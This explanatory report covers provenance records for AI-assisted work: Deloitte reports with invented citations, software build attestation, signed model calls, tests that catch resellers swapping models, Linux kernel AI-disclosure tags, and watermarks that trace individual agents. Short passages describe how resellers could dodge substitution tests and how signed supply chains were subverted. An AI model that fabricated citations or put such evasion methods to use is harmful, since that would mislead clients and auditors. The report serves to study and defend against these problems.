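If a model invents references in one report, the team that used it may have used it the same way in others. A manufacturer that finds a faulty part can look up which products contain it and recall them, but Australian officials had no equivalent list of which Deloitte reports were written with AI.

Instead, the Department of Finance had to write to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an *Australian Financial Review* story. The department pointed out the errors and asked about any wider concerns with the firm's work. On 27 October it also asked Deloitte how the firm had made sure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". Agencies could report only what they had noticed, and the employment department had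 not noticed the invented works until a journalist called.

A good record of AI use could save a firm time when it has to check past reports. Suppose a firm delivered 300 reports in a year and a model completed the citations in 32 of them. If checking a report takes ten hours, checking them all takes 3,000 hours and checking only those 32 takes 320. But if staff logged only 24 of the 32 uses, a search of the log would miss eight affected reports and could give the firm false confidence in those eight. The firm could reduce that risk by checking a random sample of the reports with no logged AI use.

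Similar errors turned up in work by a separate Deloitte firm in Canada. In November 2025 the news site The Independent reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had produced for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The plan had cost nearly C$1.6 million and had been public since May. Deloitte said it had selectively used AI to support some of the citation work, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI.

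The Canadian case then turned into a dispute over who was accountable for the report. Someone complained to the province's accounting regulator, which can suspend or restrict a firm's licence. According to Canadian Accountant, the regulator replied in a letter dated 28 May 2026 that it could not investigate because the province had contracted with Deloitte Inc. rather than Deloitte LLP. A provenance record naming the responsible legal entity might have helped the complainant understand this sooner. It would not have given the regulator authority over Deloitte Inc., because that authority depends on the law and on how the province wrote the contract.

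Government buyers have started asking for more disclosure. Newfoundland and Labrador introduced revised tender templates and submission forms on 15 January 2026, according to Canadian Accountant. Australian officials have told the large consulting firms they will have to specify where they used generative AI on government contracts, HRD reports. Canada's federal government, defending a separate Deloitte contract, said all its contracts include conditions on the use of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

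These rules still rely on contractors to know and report what their staff did. Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about AI, and the New Jersey intern was already under a ban. A disclosure form would probably have caught an honest oversight by Deloitte's team, but the intern could have left it blank. An automatic log would depend less on staff being honest. Deloitte hosts MyAssist in its own private cloud, so it could in principle record each request and link it to the document that used the answer. It could not do this for a personal ChatGPT account, and a log that covered only MyAssist could make a report look free of AI when its citations came from another AI tool.

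## Build attestation in software, and how it could record a model call

If Deloitte had logged every request to MyAssist, its client would still have had to trust Deloitte's copy of the log. Software makers have dealt with a similar problem by publishing signed build histories that outsiders can check.

They began doing so partly because of the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes how intruders planted a program in the company's build system that added malicious code during each build. The resulting updates opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the malicious code, because it was added during the build. SolarWinds' signature on the updates was valid, but it showed only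 who had released the files, not how they were built.

### What a signed statement contains

The most common attestation format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines four top-level fields. The example values below describe version 3.0.0 of the JavaScript package sigstore and come from a guest post on the blog of SLSA, a set of security levels for software production.

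| Field | What it contains | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of the statement format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| `subject` | The items the statement is about, each with one or more hashes and an optional name | The package file and its hash |
| `predicateType` | The kind of claim, so that software can interpret the rest | SLSA build provenance, version 1 |
| `predicate` | The claim itself | The build instructions, the exact version of the source code, and the service that ran the build |

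A verifier matches the subject by hash alone, so renaming the file doesn't affect the match. The signature is in an envelope around the statement and covers all four fields.

The predicate can contain almost anything, as long as its writer and reader agree on its type. Developers already use other predicate types for test results and code reviews, and somebody could define one for a call to a language model.

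### How much a build record can be trusted

A build record is more reliable if the person who ordered the build cannot write or alter the record. SLSA's specification defines three build levels based on this idea. The current version, 1.2, also adds a source track with four levels, which cover how the source code was produced.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of the build exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned |
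| Build 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record |
| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach |
| Source 1 | The project uses version control |
| Source 2 | The project preserves its history, and the hosting service issues a signed record for each new version |
| Source 3 | The hosting service enforces the project's own rules for changes |
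| Source 4 | Two trusted people review every change to protected code |

SLSA's definition of a source limits how much these levels can show about AI. A source is anything that a person wrote or reviewed directly, and SLSA does not trace its history further back. If a model writes a function and a developer reviews it, the function counts as source, just as if the developer had typed it. Identifying which lines came from the model requires a separate record, which some coding agents keep.

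Signing also has to be easy, or developers will not do it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, lets people sign their models with long-lived keys. Few do, probably because managing the keys is tedious and error-prone, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of this work. The developer's software creates a new key and logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the key to the account for ten minutes. The software signs the statement, discards the key and adds an entry to a public log called Rekor.

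Nobody can delete or change an entry in the log without detection. Years later, a verifier can use the log to confirm that the signature was made in those ten minutes. A developer can also search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. Sigstore does not check whether the signed statements are true.

### Rejecting items without the right statements

SLSA's specification notes that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". A verifier program usually does the inspection automatically. It checks that a trusted build service signed the statement and that the file's hash matches the subject. It then compares the predicate with the expected values for that package, such as the official source repository. SLSA advises rejecting any package whose record contains a build setting that the verifier does not recognise.

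The guest post on SLSA's blog shows how a policy can link several statements. Its policy for the sigstore package requires separate statements about the source, the build and the release. The build may use only source code that appears in the source statement, and the released file must be one that the build produced.

The verifier then signs a summary of the result. Users can check this summary without repeating the full verification, and can reject one that is more than, say, 24 hours old.

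### A model-call statement for the memo

The same format could record how the contractor's passage got into the funding memo. The statement below illustrates this with an invented predicate type, model name and hashes.

```
type:            in-toto Statement, version 1
subject:         passage-english.txt, hash 7c1e...
predicate type:  model call, version 0.1
predicate:
  input:         passage-portuguese.txt, hash b92d...
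  instruction:   hash 41f0...
  model:         example-translator-3
  time:          12 November 2026, 14:03 UTC
  operator:      the contractor's account
envelope:        signed by the translation service
```

The statement contains hashes instead of the texts, so the contractor can share it without revealing the Portuguese draft. Hashing does not protect very short texts. If the output could only be "eligible" or "not eligible", anyone with the hash could hash both and see which one matches.

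Now suppose that every later tool also signs a statement, and that everyone passes the statements on with the files.

| Step | Input | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Portuguese passage, b92d... | English passage, 7c1e... | Translation service |
| Review | English passage, 7c1e... | No new file | Contractor |
| Assembly | English passage, 7c1e...; interview summary, 5a3b...; chart, c8d4...; analyst's draft, 03aa... | Memo, d60c... | Word processor's server |
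| AI editing | Memo, d60c... | Edited memo, e5d8... | Word processor's server |
| Export | Edited memo, e5d8... | PDF, 90b6... | Agency's document server |

A verifier would work backwards from the PDF. It would compute the PDF's hash, 90b6..., find the export statement with that subject, and then look for the statement about the edited memo. It would continue until it reached files with no statement of their own.

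If the official trusts the signers, they can conclude that nobody has changed the PDF since the agency exported it and that an AI assistant edited the memo before then. They also know that one file in the memo was an English passage that the service attributes to a particular model. The contractor has signed a statement that they compared the passage with the Portuguese.

The chain does not show that the translation is accurate, that the contractor compared the texts carefully, or that the passage reached the final memo intact. A verifier cannot tell from hashes whether one file contains part of another, and so would need the files themselves to see whether the assistant had reworded the passage.

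The verifier would also find no statement about the origin of the interview summary, the chart or the analyst's draft. If the policy required one for every part, the verifier would reject the memo and list those three files. The list would be useful because nobody had checked the summary or the chart. But the meeting tool could satisfy the policy by signing a statement about its model call, even though nobody had replayed the recording, so the agency would have to require review statements as well.

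### A published proposal for signed model calls

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes something close to the translation statement. AEX is an extension to the APIs that programs use to call language models. The provider signs each response, and the signature links a hash of the request to a hash of the answer. If a trusted intermediary changes the request or the answer, for example by removing a name from the answer, it signs a receipt that links the old hash to the new one.

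Models often send their answers in pieces, so AEX links the pieces together. In simplified form, the chain starts from the request and adds each piece in turn:

$$c_0 = \mathrm{hash}(\text{request}), \qquad c_i = \mathrm{hash}\big(c_{i-1},\ \mathrm{hash}(i, \text{piece}_i)\big).$$

The provider signs the final value. If someone removes, adds or reorders pieces, the recipient computes a different final value and the check fails.

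If a client marks the signature as required, a provider that cannot supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. AEX also lets the client add a random number to the request before hashing it, which makes short requests harder to guess.

Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations. AEX also stops where the translation service returns its answer, so it would cover the first row of the memo's table but not the assembly or the PDF. Even for that row, Guan says the signature doesn't show that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced the answer.

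### Four conditions that software meets more easily than documents

Attestation works well for software partly because a published package's bytes stay the same. If a developer changes the package, SLSA advises publishing a new release with a new attestation. Office documents change much more often, and simply resaving a Word file can change its hash, as would exporting the memo again.

Copying and pasting breaks the chain more thoroughly. Suppose the contractor pastes the English passage into an email instead of attaching the file, and the email program replaces one straight apostrophe with a curly one. The text then has a completely different hash, so the verifier can no longer connect it to the translation statement. The same happens if the analyst retypes a single sentence. The verifier cannot tell from the mismatch whether the analyst changed one word or replaced the whole passage.

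Software could repair some of these breaks. It could ignore differences in punctuation and spacing, much as AEX ignores differences in the layout of requests and answers. It could also hash each paragraph separately, so that retyping one sentence of a five-paragraph passage would leave four paragraphs matching. Neither method helps once an AI assistant has edited every paragraph. Only the editing program can then preserve the link, by signing hashes of the text before and after the edit.

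A broken chain at least shows that something is missing. But if the analyst copies two paragraphs from a personal chatbot account into the draft, no statement records the model call, so the chain has no break. The word processor signs the file with those paragraphs in it, and every later statement is valid.

From Build Level 2, the service that runs a software build also writes the record, so the developer does not have to remember to do it. A translation service could likewise record each translation, because it receives the Portuguese text and returns the English. Only the contractor can record the comparison of the two texts, because it happens outside the service.

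SLSA promotes build attestation but still discloses AI writing with a simple note, as at the end of its blog post about a recent attack, which Claude helped to write (SLSA, 2026). The note does not identify the model version, the parts Claude wrote, or who checked them.

Even in software, it is hard to guarantee that a build record lists every input. At Build Level 3, the record must include every setting that the developer supplied, but the list of other components need only be a best effort. Developers can partly compensate by rebuilding the package from the listed inputs and comparing it with the original. For some software the two should be identical, so a difference suggests that someone tampered with the build or left something off the list.

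Repeating a model call is a much weaker check. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*. If a second translation differs from the first, the cause could be a hidden instruction or ordinary randomness.

Finally, a package registry can automatically reject an unsigned upload, and an installer can reject an unsigned download, before anyone runs the code. The official who receives the memo has a deadline and probably no program to check its records. A rule that rejected every memo with an incomplete chain could also reject a lot of honest work. If each of the five steps in the memo's table independently kept its record 90% of the time, only about 59% of memos would arrive with a complete chain.

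These conditions are easiest to meet inside one organisation. An agency can choose a word processor that signs its edits, keep the drafts on one server, and have its grants system list any part that lacks a statement. It has much less control over a contractor who works in another country and sends text by email.

### Model signing and AI bills of materials

In the memo's chain, the only evidence of which model did the translation is the service's own claim. Model developers can at least sign the file containing a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that signs this file with Sigstore. Before loading the model, the server checks the file's hash, the signature and the accompanying records, and stops if any check fails.

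This protects the company running the server from a tampered model. Google's white paper describes cases in 2023 and early 2024 in which people downloaded shared models that contained malicious code. But the contractor cannot see which file the translation service loaded. A model card, the document in which developers describe a model, does not help, because it has no cryptographic link to the model that is running, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

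An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or AI product, such as the base model, training datasets and software. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find which of their products contain a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for these lists, both have fields for models and datasets. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish such a list from signed provenance, which also covers how the developer made the product and is harder to tamper with.

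A coding model released in March 2026 shows what a bill of materials could add. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched the model as Composer 2. Users then found references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When they pressed Cursor for an explanation, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

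Cursor had permission to use Moonshot's model, Kimi. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an "authorized commercial partnership". But a call record that correctly named Composer 2 would not have revealed that it was built on Kimi.

Even the later explanation was imprecise. eWeek reported that a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) described it as a quarter of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. A bill of materials at launch would have named the base model if Cursor had filled it in honestly.

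### Proving which model ran

Attested hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a hash of the program they loaded. If that program accepted only model weights with a published hash and signed each answer together with the request, a verifier could link the English passage to a particular model without trusting the translation service. The verifier would still have to trust the chip's maker and the program.

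In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that four large providers, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did not let customers request attested hardware for ordinary model calls in September 2026, and none issued a certificate for each answer. The necessary hardware exists, and Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, not missing technology.

Ansari expects attested hardware for model calls to take roughly two to three years, and certificates for individual answers to take five to ten. Providers could also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, but for the largest models such a proof takes far too much time and computing power for commercial use.

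Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. When a developer sends that reasoning back in a later request, the company can check that its own model produced it. An outsider cannot use the signature to prove which model wrote a finished answer.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a certificate for models that run on a user's own device. For each answer, the certificate would record the time, the device, the software version, the model's level of quantisation (how far its weights are rounded to save memory), and hashes of the question, the answer and the weights. A security chip would sign the record. However, that kind of chip does not run the model, so it would sign whatever the device's software gave it. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that nobody has altered the software.

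### Resellers that swap models

A company can also sell access to one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes as a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned version, or an entirely different model. Any of these could cost the seller less, and the customer would see only the text that came back.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Researchers often use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

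They then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven (46%) failed a test meant to identify the model from its answers, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

The drop in accuracy shows that customers did not get what the official service would have given them, but it does not establish why. The resellers could have altered the requests or cut off the answers, for example. Zhang and colleagues treat even a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof, and they do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

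A customer can now run such a test for less than five US cents. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so the pattern of answers can help identify the model. The test uses five such questions and 250 requests, and compares the answers with those from a source known to run the right model.

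For each question $j$, the test computes a p-value $p_j$, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sources behave identically. It then combines the five. With equal weights, the formula is

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\big[(0.5-p_j)\pi\big], \qquad p\approx \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

This method gives a lot of weight to one very clear difference. If four questions show nothing unusual ($p_j=0.5$) and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A simple average would be about 0.4 and hide the difference. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across all 240 possible swaps among 16 models.

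At the usual threshold of 0.05, an honest reseller tested once a month would have about a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The test can also flag a reseller that runs the right model with a different setting or hidden instruction.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore harmless changes of this kind. It flagged a swapped model 78% of the time, and a small change in the randomness of the answers only 8% of the time. But it flagged the correct model 61% of the time when its reasoning effort changed between the lowest and highest settings. A customer who sees a flag should therefore ask about settings before accusing anyone of fraud.

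Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller could try to avoid detection by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the advertised model. It could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect.

These tests do much better than detectors that try to identify the exact model from one finished text, because the tester can ask the same question many times. But they cannot show which model translated the memo's passage last month. The reseller could have changed models since then, so only a record made at the time of the call would identify the one it used.

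### Valid signatures on malicious software

Requiring signatures does not stop a trusted person from signing something harmful. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the right to publish its releases, and in early 2024 signed two versions that contained a backdoor. The signatures were valid because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

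Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the project's public source code. A build record could have exposed that difference, though Jia Tan could have avoided exposure by adding the code to the public source as well. Source Level 4, which requires two trusted people to review every change, would have been a bigger obstacle, but small volunteer projects often lack a second trusted reviewer with enough time.

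In May 2026, attackers who were not maintainers obtained valid build records. They published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages in total. According to SLSA, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured automatic job ran their code with the project's privileges. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of components that later jobs reuse. When the official release job loaded the cache, the attackers' code stole a temporary login token from the job's memory and used it to publish the packages.

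The build records listed the correct source repository, build service and release job, so a verifier checking for those details would have accepted the malicious packages.

Several reports described the packages as having valid Build Level 3 records. SLSA replies that the build service met only Level 2, because Level 3 would have prevented one job from tampering with another's cache. The confusion is understandable, since the guest post on SLSA's own blog had credited the same GitHub build service with Level 3 in its sample summary. Because build services do not prove their level in each record, the verifier relies on its own list of how far to trust each service, and that list can be wrong.

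In a similar attack on the memo, a malicious word processor add-on could change the grant amount just before the server signed the edited file, and every later statement would still be valid. To detect the change, the official would have to compare the amount with an earlier draft or ask the analyst.

Both TanStack release jobs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

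## Records of AI contributions kept by coding agents and multi-agent systems

A signed build record can identify the exact source code behind a software package, but not which lines a model wrote. When programmers record that at all, they usually do it in a commit message. A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the system most software projects use to track their history. Its message can end with trailers, which are lines with a label and a value. The trailer "Co-authored-by" credits a second author, and some coding agents add it by default with their own name. The Linux kernel project used a separate label, "Assisted-by".

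Suppose a developer has a coding agent write a function that adds up an applicant's costs in the funding agency's grants software. In the kernel's original format, the commit message might look like this.

```
grants: add function to total project costs

Add up the cost lines in an application and
reject any line that has no currency.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
Signed-off-by: A. Developer <dev@agency.example>
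```

The first trailer names the AI tool, the model version and a code-checking program called sparse. Either the developer or the agent can write it, and nobody verifies it. A contributor adds "Signed-off-by" to certify that they have the right to submit the code, but despite its name, it is also typed text.

Git computes each commit's identifier as a hash that covers the commit message, so later editing a trailer in that message creates a commit with a different identifier. Developers can also sign commits digitally, but many don't, and a signature would show only who vouched for the trailer.

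### The Linux kernel's AI tag

Kernel developers agreed on a policy for AI tools at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, and Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs* put it in writing that December. A patch is a proposed change that developers email to the maintainers who review and apply it. In March 2026, Corbet's *[PATCH] docs* (2026) added the disclosure rule to the main guide for submitting patches so that more contributors would see it.

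By July some developers wanted to drop the rule. Jeff Layton gave three reasons: not everyone followed it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the project should get people to follow the rule. He didn't mind if contributors made up a name for the model, because the tag's purpose was to signal that they had used one (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, pointed out that some contributors might be using unreleased products whose names were not public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

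The developers first tried a compromise. Corbet's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches before applying them. The short form then entered the official policy, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. It removed the advertising but also the model version, so if a particular version turned out to make the same mistake repeatedly, maintainers could no longer search for the commits it had helped with.

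In reply to Corbet, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a more informative version, "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which he had already taught a coding agent to write. A reviewer could see from it what the model did, which is often more useful than knowing the model's name. For example, a reviewer might check the tests more carefully if the same model had written both the tests and the code.

In October 2026 Levin, who had written the original policy, proposed removing the tag. Kroah-Hartman now agreed, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that clear expectations about AI were still necessary even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools and that developers should be judged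 on whether they understand their code. This is a good argument against banning AI, but a disclosure rule would still let developers use it.

The Linux kernel documentation no longer asks for the tag. It still prohibits AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by", and it makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. Their examples include a function written by a chatbot and a file that a coding assistant generated and a person cleaned up.

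Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They now prefer to have this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids trailers that credit an AI tool, as a reply in the kernel discussion noted.

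This partly answers Layton's question about purpose. A cover letter is enough for a reviewer deciding how carefully to read a patch this week. It is much less convenient for someone investigating a bug in five years, because Git does not store the cover letter with the code. That person would have to find the original email in the mailing-list archive, with no guarantee that it described the right patch.

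LPAR, a personal blog critical of the change, argues that it could also weaken the kernel's open-source licence. The US Copyright Office tells applicants to separate human-written material from AI-generated material, which LPAR says is impossible if nobody records the difference. LPAR concludes that nobody could then enforce the licence, but this goes further than the guidance it quotes, which is about how to fill in an application. The old tag would not have solved the problem, because it marked whole commits rather than specific lines.

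### How many commits the tag missed

Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had an "Assisted-by" tag. Developers believed actual AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the tagging rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

If every tag was correct and a share $u$ of all commits used AI, the tag identified $0.10/u$ of them. The chance that an untagged commit also used AI was

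$$\frac{u-0.10}{0.90}.$$

If AI helped with 20% of commits, the tag appeared on half of those commits, and about 11% of untagged commits used AI. If AI helped with 50%, the tag appeared on only a fifth of them, and about 44% of untagged commits used AI. A maintainer could reasonably assume that an untagged patch was human-written in the first case, but not in the second.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, since the count includes only the tags that remain. Maintainers also lowered the count by removing tags from contributors who had disclosed their AI use. Measuring the omissions would require an independent record of AI use for a sample of contributors, such as logs from their coding tools.

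The trend is just as hard to interpret. Only 31 commits in Linux 7.0 had the tag, compared with roughly 1,850 in the 7.3 count. Use of AI agents surely grew over those three releases, but so did awareness of the rule, and it is unclear from the counts how much each contributed to the increase.

A yes-or-no tag may also become less meaningful as AI enters other parts of the process. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel maintainers check each patch for problems with several leading models, and also use models to write and edit commit messages. A person could therefore write every line of a patch and still make the final changes in response to an AI review.

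### Tracing individual lines

Agent Trace, an open format that Cursor proposed in January 2026, records AI contributions by line instead of by commit. For each range of lines, the coding tool records the file, the version of the code, and whether the contributor was a person, an AI, a mixture of the two or unknown. It can also record the model and a link to the conversation that produced the code. An optional hash of the lines helps to find them if they move.

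For the cost function, a record might attribute lines 12 to 51 to a particular model. This would help a developer who finds a bug on line 30 more than a trailer would, and the linked conversation could show what the model had been asked to do. The format does not include a signature, so a record's reliability depends on the tool that wrote it and where the project stores it.

Neither kind of record follows the function automatically wherever it goes.

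| What happens to the function | Commit trailer | Line-level record |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rewrites 10 of its 40 lines | Stays with the original commit, which Git still links to the other 30 lines | Needs a new entry for the 10 lines; a hash of all 40 no longer matches |
| A developer squashes several commits into one | Survives only if someone keeps it in the new message | Refers to the old commit, so a tool has to update it |
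| Someone pastes the function into another repository | Lost | Lost, unless someone also copies the record |
| The project releases a package | Usually not in the package, but still in the source history | Usually not in the package, but available if the project publishes it |

Squashing replaces several commits with one, which many projects do to keep their history short. Suppose an agent's commit contains a 40-line function, and two later commits contain 210 lines of tests and fixes that the developer wrote. If the developer writes a new message without the trailer crediting the agent, the combined commit looks entirely human. If they keep the trailer, it covers all 250 lines, though the developer wrote 84% of them. Either way, readers can be misled about who wrote the code, even if everyone followed the rules.

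An ordinary edit can also hide the trailer without deleting it. Git can show which commit last changed each line, but after a developer reformats the whole file, it will normally show the reformatting commit. The original trailer can still be found by searching further back in the history.

Copying code to another repository can lose more of the record of AI involvement. A project that imports the original commit can keep its message, but if someone pastes only the function, the new repository's history for that code starts with the person who pasted it. The hash in an Agent Trace record could still match the unchanged lines, but only someone who already had the record and thought to compare them would find the match.

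After a release, a user can follow the package's build record back to the exact commit and read its trailers. This works only if the repository is still available and the project hasn't removed the trailers by squashing commits.

### Marking each agent's words

Git preserves a project's commits by default. Systems in which several AI agents (here, models with assigned roles such as researching, drafting or checking) write a text together often have no equivalent record once someone copies out the result.

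If the funding agency automated its memo, one agent might summarise the interview, another describe local conditions, a third write the budget section and a fourth the recommendation. If the budget contained an invented cost and the logs had not been kept, nobody could tell from the memo which agent had invented it.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting this information in the wording itself. Their method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent a secret key. Before a model generates a token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. After the word "total", one agent's key might favour "cost" and another's "spending", a difference that a reader would not notice.

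An auditor who has all the keys can later look for these patterns. For each token $j$ and agent $a$, the auditor computes a value $x_j(a)$, which tends to be higher if that agent's key favoured the token. The auditor then averages the values over a window of 64 tokens:

$$f(t,a)=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=t}^{t+63}x_j(a).$$

A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote the text, because any agent could have chosen "cost". Averaging over 64 tokens cancels out most of the random variation. If the values for single tokens were independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.125, so even a small consistent preference would stand out.

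The auditor looks for where one agent's text ends and another's begins by moving the window along the text and tracking the gap between the two highest averages. This gap narrows when the window covers text from two agents. The auditor then uses a standard statistical test for changes in a sequence to find the likely boundaries, and assigns each stretch between them to the agent with the highest average.

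Short windows contain too little evidence, and long ones blur the boundaries. In one four-agent setting, Nian and colleagues found that accuracy was 81% with 16-token windows, 86% with 64 tokens and 84% with 128. Two runs with 256 tokens gave 77% and 64%. A one-line correction by a checking agent would probably be too short to detect.

### How accurately the marks identify an agent

In their main experiment, Nian and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in groups of four, five or six agents. They arranged the agents in a chain, a tree or a star with one agent at the centre, and ran 484 examples in each of the nine settings. They compared their method with several others that also received only the text.

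| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19–32% |
| Matching the text to a prototype of each agent, without marks | 73–77% |
| Two existing watermarks, with a separate key for each agent | 74–84% |
| Implicit execution tracing | 82–87% |

Implicit execution tracing performed best in every setting, but its advantage over the best existing watermark was only 2 to 7 percentage points. The unmarked method did surprisingly well, presumably because agents with different roles write about different things. That method would be less useful if two agents had similar roles. Implicit execution tracing had a larger advantage in recovering which agent's text followed which, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect.

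For a 4,000-token memo, 85% accuracy would mean assigning about 600 tokens to the wrong agent. That accuracy is enough to decide which agent to investigate first, but not to prove that a particular agent wrote a disputed sentence.

In a second experiment, Nian and colleagues tested whether the recovered names help to explain failures. They gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, transcripts in which a group of agents had made a known mistake, and asked it to identify the agent responsible. With the agents' names in the transcript, the model was right in 35% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure. Without the names, it was right in at most 4%. Restoring the names from the marks raised this to between 22% and 24%.

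The marks did not noticeably reduce performance on two sets of 100 maths problems. With so few problems, though, the test could have missed a drop of several percentage points.

They also withstood some changes to the text. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference, and translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. In these tests the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

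A bigger limitation is that the text in the main experiment was the agents' messages joined together. In many real systems, a final agent reads the others' work and writes a new answer. Because the method marks words as an agent generates them, most of that answer would carry the final agent's mark. If the final agent repeated the invented cost, the auditor could tell that it wrote the sentence but not that the error came from the budget agent.

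The detector, as Nian and colleagues describe it, chooses the best match among the registered agents. If a person added a paragraph by hand, the auditor would need an extra rule, such as a minimum score, to avoid assigning it to an agent. The method also assumes that all agents cooperate, and it is not designed to stop someone from removing a mark or forging another agent's.

### Cited sources and influential sources

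Knowing which agent wrote a passage does not establish what the agent based it on. Many systems answer questions by giving a model retrieved documents and having it cite some of them. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out that a citation shows which source the model cited as its basis, but a different document may have changed the answer more.

They test this by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. Each document gets an influence score,

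$$\phi=0.8\,\Delta a+0.2\,\Delta c,$$

where $\Delta a$ measures how much the words of the answer changed and $\Delta c$ how much the citations changed, both from 0 to 1. If the old and new answers share 6 of the 10 different words they contain between them, and the citations stay the same, then $\Delta a$ is 0.4 and the score is 0.32.

ProvenAI then checks each document's influence score against the citations. It counts a cited document as used if the score is high and as a "hallucinated citation" if the score is low, even though the document is real. It also flags uncited documents with high scores, which readers would otherwise not know about.

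Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which received ten documents and could cite two. It scored 72% on citing the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence but answered 54% of the questions correctly, so good citations did not guarantee a correct answer.

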